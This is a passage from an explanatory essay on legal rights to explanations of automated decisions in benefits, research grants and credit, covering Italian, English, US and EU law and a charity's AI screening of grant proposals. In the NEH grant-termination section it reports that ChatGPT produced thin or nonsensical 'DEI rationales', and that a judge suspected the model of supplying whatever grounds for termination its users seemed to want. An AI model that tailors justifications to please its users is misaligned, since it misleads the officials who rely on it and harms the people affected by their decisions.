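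Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, has set out more general principles. Its cases arose from a school reform in which an algorithm assigned teachers to posts, sometimes far from home and in ways that seemed to ignore their preferences. In April 2019 the court held that a public body may use an algorithm only if people can find out who built it, how it works, what priorities it applies and which data it uses. The public body must also translate the technical formula into a legal rule that the people affected and the judge can understand. In a ruling that December, the court added that an algorithm should not be the only basis for a decision that seriously affects someone, and that it must not discriminate. The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information about the algorithm, reasoning that a company that supplies software for public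 decisions accepts the transparency those decisions require.

These rulings concerned jobs, but their reasoning applies to money too. The teachers' algorithm applied priorities that officials had written, so somebody could in principle explain it completely. It is less clear how the same standard would apply to a large neural network. Read literally, the Italian principles would bar public bodies from using such a model to make decisions until someone can explain it.

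### The landlord's request

Two recent English judgments concern benefit decisions that staff made almost automatically. Software could easily reproduce the same fault, though no algorithm was involved in these cases. The Department for Work and Pensions can send the housing part of a claimant's Universal Credit straight to the landlord if this appears necessary to protect the claimant or someone in the household. Its guidance treated councils and other social landlords as "trusted partners", whose requests staff could grant "without further investigation". In *Roberts* (2025), the High Court held that fairness required the department to tell claimants about such a request, and let them respond, before redirecting the money.

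*R (Shakoor) v The Secretary of State for Work & Pensions* (Burns, 2026) concerned Debbie Jane Shakoor, who became the tenant of a council bungalow on 6 May 2024. The next day the Department for Work and Pensions agreed to pay £575.38 a month of her benefit to the council, which had reported that she had severe debts and a history of rent arrears. Shakoor replied that she had no arrears on a home she had only just moved into. She asked for a decision with reasons, and the department answered that it didn't have to give any because this type of decision couldn't be appealed. A member of staff guessed on the telephone that the council wanted "to cut out the middleman", but could see no record of arrears.

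The department gave its reasons in August 2024, after she had begun legal action. It cited debt and arrears but did not say whether redirecting the money was necessary to protect her, which was the legal test. Burns inferred that officials had never considered the question, either in May or when they reviewed the decision in August. The case illustrates the argument from error, since the stated reasons gave the judge good evidence of a mistake that was not visible in the decision alone.

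Burns declared the May decision unlawful but would not order the department to issue fresh reasons, because Shakoor already knew the old ones and had challenged them effectively. The money was still going to the council at the time of the judgment. By then, the department had changed its guidance to give claimants 14 days to object and to require an official to make the decision.

Sales considers cases where a public body at first has only an automated result and gives reasons later. English courts resist reasons that replace or add to earlier ones, because even honest officials may reshape their account to suit the legal challenge. If nobody gave reasons at the time, courts have sometimes accepted later ones. Sales thinks they should in principle be more willing to do so for automated decisions, since requiring immediate reasons might remove the speed that made the system useful. But they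 should examine any later account carefully, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the result without help.

That concession makes sense only for some systems. If a council has kept the tenant's file and the version of the software it used, it can rerun the coded rules a month later and find exactly why she was refused. A language model's later explanation is not guaranteed to give the actual reason, so a court could ask how the authority obtained its reasons before deciding whether to accept them.

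Sales also asks whether the public body may use the system at all, a question that comes before any duty to explain. When Parliament gives a particular person discretion, that person must consider individual circumstances and cannot simply adopt somebody else's answer. A human who oversees an automated decision should have the authority and competence to change it, and should have considered all the relevant data. The question is easier for benefit decisions, because Parliament has expressly allowed computers to make many of them. Sales suggests that, for discretionary decisions, it may be lawful to use AI only as an aid, for instance to flag cases for closer human attention.

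### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In a much larger American case, a language model supplied reasons for withdrawing money. In early April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and public education. The agency had already reviewed and awarded these grants, and some recipients had taken leave from their jobs to do the work.

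In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (NEH), Judge Colleen McMahon describes how this happened. NEH staff first rated existing grants by how closely they related to subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding, chiefly diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's office, then took over. Neither had experience managing grants or judging humanities work. One of them, Justin Fox, looked for more grants to cut among those that staff had not linked to DEI.

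Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from a spreadsheet, and nobody at DOGE read the applications. Using a standard prompt, Fox asked whether the description related "at all to DEI" and told the model to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters", starting with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The answers went into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale".

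One of the projects, "How the City Became Plastic", was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste rules. ChatGPT answered yes, explaining that the industry had influenced municipal officials to favour plastics, which affected waste management and infrastructure codes. The explanation ended with the tag "#DEI". It summarises the project fairly well but gives no reason for connecting the project with DEI. At nearly 180 characters, it is also over the length limit.

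Michael McDonald, then the NEH's acting chairman, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He later accepted under oath that some of the rationales lawyers showed him were inadequate or, in McMahon's summary, "simply did not make sense". One concerned a plan to digitise old books with movable flaps. ChatGPT had linked the plan to DEI because it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said mischaracterised the grant.

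McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted grounds for termination, and supplied them. That is possible, but nobody tested it. The wording of the prompt may be enough to explain the answers, since almost any humanities project relates to diversity "at all" if diversity is left undefined.

The recipients saw none of these rationales. The version of the termination letter that McMahon reproduces stated instead that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that it materially failed to comply with its terms, and that the NEH was moving its funds in a new direction to further the president's agenda. The letter did not mention DEI. The accusation of non-compliance had no basis, because DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had broken the terms of a grant.

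Even the spreadsheet may not have contained the real reasons. On 1 April McDonald wrote to Fox that some of the rationales showed that a project had no DEI component, and that those grants should continue. Fox and his colleague rejected this. Another senior NEH official testified that the two had said they were targeting any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden. The date of the award therefore probably explains many of the terminations better than the letter or ChatGPT's sentence does.

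On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grant recipients. She held that the terminations violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a history of the case, explains the first two grounds. The government had discriminated against recipients for viewpoints that it associated with DEI and for their perceived connection to the previous administration, and it had classified grants by race, sex, religion and similar characteristics. Her ruling did not rest on a failure to give proper reasons, so the terminations would still have been unlawful if the letters had been honest.

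The recipients had also argued that the government breached the Administrative Procedure Act by acting arbitrarily, without considering each grant. McMahon did not decide that claim. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about terminated grants, and the recipients would have gained nothing more by winning on it.

Although the final judgment rested on other law, the principle behind *Chenery* led to the disclosure of much of the evidence earlier in the case. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision. In December 2025 McMahon found that they did not show how anyone had chosen the grants, and that she could not accept an explanation constructed afterwards in place of the missing record. She ordered the government to produce the rest, and it handed over about 3,700 more documents, which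 revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT.

McDonald's inability to explain the decisions also helped to settle who had made them. He claimed that he was the final decider, and his name was on the letters, but he could not say why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones. McMahon treated this as a sign that he had no real authority over the outcome. The same test might apply to any official who signs a model's recommendations. If she cannot explain why one applicant succeeded and another failed, it is doubtful that she made the decision.

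The court ordered the government to withdraw every termination notice and restore the grants, according to the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation that brought one of the two lawsuits. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The issues on appeal include the equal-protection ruling, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The scholarly associations have a separate appeal about the closure of NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

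### Applicants without an entitlement

The humanities scholars had lost awards they already held. A scholar whose application the NEH had rejected would have had far fewer arguments. She could still complain of discrimination against her views or her race, but would struggle to prove it without the kind of documents McMahon forced the government to release. Section 555(e), as worded, probably entitles her to a brief statement of grounds, but a sentence telling her that other proposals ranked higher might well be enough.

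In *R (Asha Foundation) v Millennium Commission* (2003), the English Court of Appeal held that the commission had given a charity sufficient reasons for refusing it lottery money by saying that its application was less attractive than others. The commissioners might have preferred the winning bids for different reasons, and setting out each person's view of each bid would have been a heavy burden. The decision is realistic about how panels work, and for a proposal just below the cutoff the explanation may even be complete. But a proposal that failed because someone misread its budget could get the same explanation, and the applicant would never find out about the error.

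Software weakens the argument that giving reasons is too burdensome. A funder that uses a model to assess every proposal already has a score, and often a page of text, for each one. Releasing them would take very little work, although it would help only if the text described the real grounds for the decision. No British or American court appears to have reconsidered the rules on competitive grants for this reason.

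Private foundations have even less of a duty to explain refusals. The constitutional right to due process and the Administrative Procedure Act both apply to government, Article 41 applies to EU bodies, and English courts rarely review a private charity's choice of whom to fund. Charity law requires trustees to spend money on the charity's purposes, but enforcing that duty is mainly up to regulators, not rejected applicants. A rejected team might be able to rely on discrimination law, on a promise of feedback in the foundation's own rules, or on data-protection rights if the decision was about an individual, but none of these amounts to a general duty to give reasons. If the funder of muscle-disease research is a private foundation, it could rank all 300 proposals with the language model and send one-line refusals to the bottom 200 teams without breaking British or American administrative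 law.

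## What must lenders and credit scorers tell the people they refuse?

A private research funder can reject an applicant in one line, but an American bank refusing a loan cannot, even though it is also private and owes the applicant no money. Since 1976, federal law has required lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, or to tell them that they can ask for reasons. The European Union's main rules apply only when software uses personal data to make or strongly shape the decision. They can require a fuller explanation than American law does, but usually only for people who ask.

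### The American notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, religion, age and other characteristics, and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The Senate committee behind the change wanted to deter discrimination, show applicants where their credit was weak, and let them correct refusals based on wrong information.

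Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the reasons or tells the applicant about the right to request them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a model made the decision, so American lenders have been explaining computer-scored refusals for decades.

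Suppose the borrower with two recent defaults had applied to an American bank that used the same model. The bank could write:

> We refused your application mainly because of two recent defaults on your credit record. Your income was also low for the loan you requested.

It could not lawfully write this about the same refusal:

> We refused your application because it did not meet our lending standards and your score was below our minimum.

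That notice is true, but section 1002.9(b)(2) expressly treats a reference to internal standards or a failed score as insufficient. The borrower already knew he had fallen short of something, and the notice gives him nothing to check.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. Its official *Comment for 1002.9* allows a lender to write "length of residence", even though "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. But the reasons must relate to factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

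American law therefore requires lenders to give their actual reasons for refusing a loan, but not to justify them. A bank that refuses a borrower because of his past defaults must tell him so, but it doesn't have to show that it was right to count them.

The CFPB also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. That is sensible for a scorecard with a dozen factors, since four of them may account for most of a low score. It is less clearly sensible for a model that uses hundreds of features, each with a small effect, because the top four might explain only a fraction of the result. The comments also allow several methods of choosing the principal reasons. The choice of method can affect which reasons the applicant sees, and the accuracy of these methods is a separate technical question.

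Lenders that combine software with human judgement must take their reasons for a refusal from the stage the applicant failed. If a model rejects the applicant, the reasons must come from the model, but if the applicant passes the model and a loan officer then refuses the loan, they must come from what the officer reviewed. Some lenders send applicants with middling scores to an officer, and the reasons for refusing them must come from both stages. This is a good rule for any triage, since it stops an organisation from explaining a machine's rejection with reasons a person might have had.

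A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender to disclose any credit score it used in a refusal and the main factors that lowered it. The CFPB does not accept this disclosure as a substitute for the lender's own reasons. The factors explain why a credit-scoring company gave the borrower a low score. If the lender refused him because of his income, for example, and the score did not include income, the factors would not show that.

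### What the bureau withdrew

As lenders adopted more complicated models, some could no longer easily tell which factors had mattered. With Circular 2022-03, the bureau warned lenders that they could not justify breaking the law on the grounds that their technology was "too complicated, too opaque in its decision-making, or too new" (quoted in CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning*, 2022). This implied that lenders should not use a model to refuse people if they could not find the reasons for its refusals.

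The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) said that lenders could not lawfully tick the nearest reason on Regulation B's sample forms, which list common reasons for refusal, if it did not accurately and specifically describe the real one. The bureau was particularly concerned about data that applicants would not expect a lender to use, such as where they shop. A person refused over particular purchases would learn little from the phrase "purchasing history".

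The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Circulars only interpret the law, so the statute, section 1002.9, the official comments and Appendix C of the regulation all remain. Under Appendix C, ticking the closest item on a form is not enough if the lender actually used a different factor. None of these provisions contains an exception for complicated models.

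A lender could now argue that it must give only the reasons it can reasonably work out. The argument looks weak, because the comments require the "actual reasons for denial" and make no exception for reasons that are hard to identify. But lenders also respond to the chance of being caught, and the withdrawal probably made federal enforcement seem less likely. Refused applicants can still sue under the Act, but those given a plausible but false reason usually have no way of knowing it is false.

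A later change affects the other purpose of the 1976 law. Under the theory of disparate impact, a lender could be liable for a policy that treated everyone alike on paper but shut out one group much more often, unless the lender had a good enough business reason. Nobody had to prove that the lender meant to discriminate. The bureau removed this "effects test" from Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

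The rule does not change the duty to give reasons, but it makes refused applicants rely more on those reasons, which were never good at exposing discrimination. Discrimination usually shows up only when many decisions are compared, and lenders now have less legal incentive to compare them.

The rule may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations challenged it in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* called it unclear whether courts would accept the bureau's reading of the Act. For mortgages, the Fair Housing Act provides a separate basis for disparate-impact claims.

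### Massachusetts and Colorado

States can act where the federal government does not. In July 2025, Massachusetts attorney general Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company that used a statistical model in its lending decisions. She alleged that the company had not properly tested the model for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. One of the model's inputs was the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. She also alleged that an automatic rule had rejected applicants because of their immigration status, and that the company's refusal notices had not given accurate, specific reasons. The settlement required the company to test and document its models, but no court ruled on the allegations.

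The college default rate shows what an applicant can and cannot learn from a notice. An honest notice would have named it, and an applicant with an excellent personal record might have been surprised to learn that other people's defaults counted against her. She could have complained that this was unfair. But she could not have learned from her own letter that the factor lowered the scores of Black and Hispanic applicants more than those of white applicants, which the attorney general needed the company's records to discover.

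Colorado tried to go further with a general law on high-risk AI, passed in 2024, which covered lending and essential government services, among other things. After an unfavourable decision, an organisation would have had to disclose the principal reasons, how far the AI system had contributed, and the kinds and sources of data it had used. The person could then have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible. Regulation B doesn't give refused borrowers this right to appeal.

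This version never took effect. Legislators moved its start date from February to June 2026 after technology companies and the governor objected, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law due to apply from January 2027. The new law drops much of what the original required of companies before they use a system, but broadly keeps the requirements to give people an explanation, a chance to correct data and human review after a refusal.

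### The European right to ask

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law includes the refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

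Article 15(1)(h) lets a person subject to such a decision demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Its meaning was unclear for years. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that it required only a general account of the system, because the one passage that mentions an explanation of a particular decision is in the law's preamble, which is not binding by itself.

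Two credit cases settled much of this question. The SCHUFA case began when a bank refused a German woman a loan after consulting her credit score, and she asked the scoring company, SCHUFA, for information. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but would not disclose the weights. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2023, ruling that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Had the court agreed with SCHUFA, the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the bank had never seen the calculation and SCHUFA could have refused to explain it. The judgment did not determine how much information she should get, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out.

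That question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret.

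The company lost in October 2019 but disclosed nothing more to CK, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. Yet the assessment used for the phone contract had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

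CK sued again, and the Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert said this included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

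The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it reached. Even if the calculation is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court derived this from the right to contest a decision, which would be of little use to someone who did not know the grounds for the decision.

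But the Court also held that a company cannot meet this duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail. An explanation must be concise and intelligible, and few applicants could use a page of equations, though some could take it to an expert. The judgment does not forbid a company from supplying the formula alongside the explanation.

The Court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A scorer could tell the borrower that without his two defaults, his estimated risk would have been 0.5, below the bank's limit of 0.6. This counterfactual explanation shows how much the defaults mattered, which an American notice can leave out.

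The judgment is less satisfactory on how to check whether an explanation is true. The Viennese court had worried that the right would be useless if companies could give false information undetected, and CK's case shows that this worry was reasonable. The Court of Justice replied that she can see and correct her personal data under a different part of Article 15, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the score it sent her differed from the one it used. That helps applicants who notice a contradiction, but those given a false, consistent explanation would have to persuade a regulator or a court to investigate it.

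### Trade secrets

Scoring companies have a real interest in secrecy, because a good model takes years of data and work to build and a competitor with the full formula could copy it. Austrian law denied people access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a country may not decide the balance between secrecy and access in advance for every case. A company that claims secrecy must show the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies if checking the explanation would reveal other people's data.

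This is a reasonable compromise, and the conflict is smaller than companies sometimes suggest. An applicant mostly needs to know which data counted and roughly how much, and one person's answer reveals very little about a model. Competitors would want the formula, which alone would not have satisfied the Court anyway. The American system avoids most of the problem in the same way, since a list of up to four factors also reveals very little.

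The objection is stronger if a scorer tells thousands of applicants exactly how each change in their data would have altered the result, because somebody could collect the answers and reconstruct much of the model. That risk is a reason to give approximate figures, or to limit how many what-if questions one person can ask, but it does not justify telling CK nothing.

The compromise takes time and expertise. A regulator has to understand the model well enough to judge whether the company's account is accurate. CK was still waiting for a proper explanation more than five years after she first won, and few people would persist that long over a €10 phone contract.

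### Gaps in the GDPR

These rulings help a refused borrower only if the decision counts as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. If a loan officer considers the score along with the borrower's payslips and a conversation, Article 22 probably does not apply, so a bank that wants to avoid explaining its refusals may be tempted to add an officer who changes very little. The SCHUFA ruling makes that harder, but how strongly a lender must draw on a score for it to apply is still disputed. The GDPR also protects only human beings, so a small company refused a loan has no claim under it. In the United States, Regulation B's comments also cover business applicants, with lighter rules for larger firms.

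The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, fills part of the gap for consumers. A lender must promptly tell applicants that it has refused them and whether it relied on automated processing of data. If it did, they can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and for a person to review it, even if the decision wasn't based solely on that processing. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. It is the nearest European equivalent to the adverse action notice, although the lender doesn't have to volunteer its principal reasons.

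### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains its own right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask a deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

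Article 86 covers decisions that are not fully automated, so a bank whose loan officer really did think about the score would owe an explanation that it might not owe under the GDPR. Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already gives the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer federation BEUC, concludes that this excludes every case where the GDPR explanation is available. It also argues that courts should interpret "meaningful" the same way in both laws, so that *Dun & Bradstreet* would affect how they read each one. That seems likely, but no court has yet confirmed it.

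Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud, as Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules* explains. It also covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It does not cover systems that only help run a benefits office. The AI Act Service Desk gives the example of software that recommends which official should assess an application.

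The Act's definition of an AI system creates a larger gap. According to the preamble, the definition should not include software that only follows rules written entirely by people. It would therefore exclude the program that refused the retired tenant over her savings, even if her council were in the EU. This exclusion does less harm than it might, because such software is the easiest kind to explain and ordinary benefits law usually requires reasons anyway. But some of the worst failures in benefits, including the Australian debt scheme, came from simple rules.

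Annex III does not mention research grants. A grant is not public assistance in the ordinary sense, and the Act's entries on education and employment concern matters such as admissions, exams and recruitment. A fellowship that amounted to hiring someone or admitting a doctoral student might come under one of those entries. An ordinary proposal, like the one on muscle disease, almost certainly does not, so a funder could use AI to rank it without owing the team an explanation under Article 86.

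On paper, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date the Act originally set for most of its provisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package to simplify EU digital law, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

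Article 86 may not apply to any system yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed to December 2027. Someone refused credit today could argue that Article 86 already covers her bank's system because Annex III lists it. The bank could reply that no listed system is legally high-risk until the classification provision takes effect. The bank's reading fits the structure of the Act better, though it makes the decision not to postpone Article 86 rather pointless.

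The European Parliament and Council kept an exemption for high-risk systems already in use before the rules start in December 2027. The exemption lasts until a system's design changes significantly, so a lender could go on using an old scoring model for years, and sell or install further copies of it, without coming under the Act. Lenders update their models regularly, so the exemption's reach will depend heavily on how much retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, so a benefits claimant may have to wait until then for a right included in the 2024 Act.

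### Public bodies

The GDPR binds public authorities as well as companies, so a claimant refused a benefit by a German agency's fully automated process can request the same explanation as CK. But a law usually authorises the automation of benefit decisions, and that law then sets the safeguards, including any right to human review, which may vary between countries. National law can also restrict the right to information for certain public purposes, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and preserves the essence of the right. The EU's own agencies follow a separate regulation with very similar rights.

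Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that allow more automated decisions. These provisions still require the decision-maker to tell the person about a significant decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The retired tenant could rely on these requirements as well as on the Housing Benefit regulations. British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet* but do not have to follow it.

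The EU may loosen its own Article 22 too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a companion bill to the AI amendments that would reword the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A lender could then treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. The regulation adopted in July 2026 amended the AI Act and two product-safety laws but not the GDPR. If the companion bill becomes law as proposed, more European lenders will be able to refuse people without human involvement, but the people they refuse could still demand an explanation under Article 15.

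## How do research funders that screen proposals with AI explain their rejections?

Rejected research teams have few of borrowers' legal rights to an explanation, so most learn only what the funder decides to tell them. Funders also have less and less time to explain rejections. Applications to 12 research funders rose by 57 per cent on average between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, which covers a study by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI). RoRI's director, James Wilsdon, and Geraint Rees of University College London wrote in *Nature* that nobody could yet say for certain whether AI had caused the increase. They warned that reviewers might soon have to choose almost arbitrarily among huge numbers of good proposals.

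Applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, rose by more than 80 per cent in seven years while the number of grants it awarded halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI to smooth peer review*. A few funders have responded to this kind of pressure by letting software remove some proposals before any specialist reads them.

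### Screening at the "la Caixa" Foundation

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, receives 500 to 700 applications a year for its main biomedical programme and has recently funded about 5 to 7 per cent of them. About 200 reviewers score the proposals from 1 to 8, and about 80 teams go on to interviews. In *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe a system the foundation built to remove weak proposals before this review. They work for the foundation and its contractors, so they are assessing their own system, though they are fairly frank about its faults.

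The system uses three small language-processing models that can classify texts but cannot write explanations. The foundation trained them on the full text of past proposals and their reviewers' scores, leaving out applicants' personal details. For the 2023 round, the bottom class consisted of proposals that had scored below 5.54. The system flags a new proposal only if all three models independently put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on earlier selection committees then look at the proposal, and if either has a reasonable doubt, it goes to peer review as usual.

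In 2022 the foundation ran the system alongside its normal process without letting it affect the results. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals. The two reviewers would have kept 30 of these and rejected the other 86, one of which won a grant in the real process. The specialists who reviewed that proposal had disagreed about it, partly because its likely impact seemed too local. At a success rate of about 6 per cent, removing 86 proposals at random would have eliminated around five winners, so the system did considerably better than chance.

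The human check worked less well. None of the 30 rescued proposals reached the interviews, and the reviewers agreed to discard the one future winner the models had flagged. They also agreed to discard another future winner, one of 13 unflagged proposals the foundation had given them to read.

The foundation put the system into actual use in 2023. The 2025 figures below come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of a *Nature* article.

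| Round | Proposals | Flagged by the models | Rescued by reviewers | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (parallel run) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

In 2023 and 2025 reviewers overturned more than a third of the models' recommendations, so they were not just accepting them automatically. It is less clear that they saved the right proposals, since only one of the 35 they saved in 2023 reached the interviews, and it did not get a grant.

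Bouzón-Arnáiz, speaking for the foundation in 2025, said, "We are taking away proposals that have no chance of being finally selected". The 2022 trial does not support that, because one of the proposals flagged for removal was selected. Since then the foundation has been unable to count its wrong rejections, because the proposals it removes never get a full review. It could estimate the number by sending a small random sample of them to the specialists.

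### Removing one section at a time

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues wanted to show reviewers, and eventually applicants, which parts of a proposal had influenced the models. They change the text and see how the result changes, which requires no access to a model's internal workings.

Suppose the team studying a rare muscle disease had applied, and a model gave its proposal a 70 per cent probability of belonging to the bottom class. The method subtracts this from 1 to get a "quality score" of 0.30. It then scores each section, such as the abstract or the methodology, as if it were the whole proposal, and compares the result with the average for that section across the round. Finally, it removes one section at a time and scores what is left. If the score rises to 0.38 without the section on ethical and social issues, that section was lowering it by 0.08, while a fall to 0.22 without the review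 of existing research would mean the review was raising it by 0.08.

The results go into a chart shaped like a spider's web, with a spoke for each section. In one example from Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, the review of existing research helped a proposal most, and the ethical and social section hurt it.

This is a real experiment on the model, so the chart faithfully shows which section caused the problem, but it doesn't show why. When reviewers asked which criteria the model used, the foundation replied that it had no specific evaluation criteria and relied only on statistical similarities to past proposals. A bad result for the ethics section may therefore reflect unusual wording, or a kind of study that reviewers had rarely seen, rather than poor plans for protecting patients. The team cannot leave the section out, because the funder expects them to discuss these matters, and the chart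 doesn't show how to rewrite it.

The method can also miss causes that run through the whole text. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that the models may flag a good proposal because it is very innovative or because its language differs from that of successful ones. If the muscle-disease team writes in slightly unusual English, every section will probably be affected, so removing one section at a time may change the score very little. To test for this, the foundation would have to edit the English without changing the science, then score the proposal again.

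Another problem is that the models were trained on complete proposals, so their output for an abstract alone, or for a proposal without its methodology, may not be a good guide to how they reached their output for the original.

A letter that reported the rejection accurately would be something like this:

> According to our three models, your proposal resembled earlier ones that received low scores. Two reviewers then looked at it briefly, and neither saw enough reason to send it for full review.

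The letter accurately gives the reason for the rejection, but that reason does not justify it, since resembling a weak proposal is not in itself a weakness. The models never see who the applicants are, so the letter also leaves out the research team, which the foundation values and its specialists assess along with the project.

The two reviewers are more likely to be able to give useful reasons, because they know what the programme is looking for. If each had written one sentence about every proposal they rejected in 2025, they would have written only 152 sentences in total. American lenders that combine a model with a loan officer must take their reasons from both stages, and a funder could voluntarily do the same.

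At a workshop after the 2022 trial, reviewers worried that knowing the models had flagged a proposal would prejudice them against it. The foundation answered that reviewers needed to know, since otherwise they would have to read every proposal in full, and that mistakenly rescuing a proposal does far less harm than mistakenly rejecting one. That is true of the harm to science, but a reviewer who rescues a proposal departs from the recommendation and may feel obliged to justify doing so, while one who agrees has less to explain. If reviewers had to give a reason for every rejection, agreeing would at least take some effort too.

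Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call explainability the system's major limitation, but they are more troubled that a rejected team could neither contest the decision nor resubmit the proposal in response to feedback. Although the foundation's ordinary peer review did not allow appeals either, they argue AI screening is different because the human check is shallow and the reviewers have an incentive to agree with the software. They want the foundation to create an appeals process and tell applicants about it.

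The "la Caixa" Foundation states in its guide to a separate programme, the HealthCare Research Call, that "No redress or appeal procedure will be admitted" when it finds an application ineligible. The guide does not describe any AI screening, so it does not show what a team rejected by the three models can do.

It does describe a different use of AI in giving reasons. Specialists must write a rationale for each score themselves and may use AI only for translation or grammar. Software then checks their reports for errors and inconsistencies, and an AI tool helps compile the selection committees' comments for applicants. This seems a better arrangement, because the people who made the judgement also supply the reasons. Applicants still have to trust that the compiled version keeps the comments that influenced the decision.

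### Keywords and a language model

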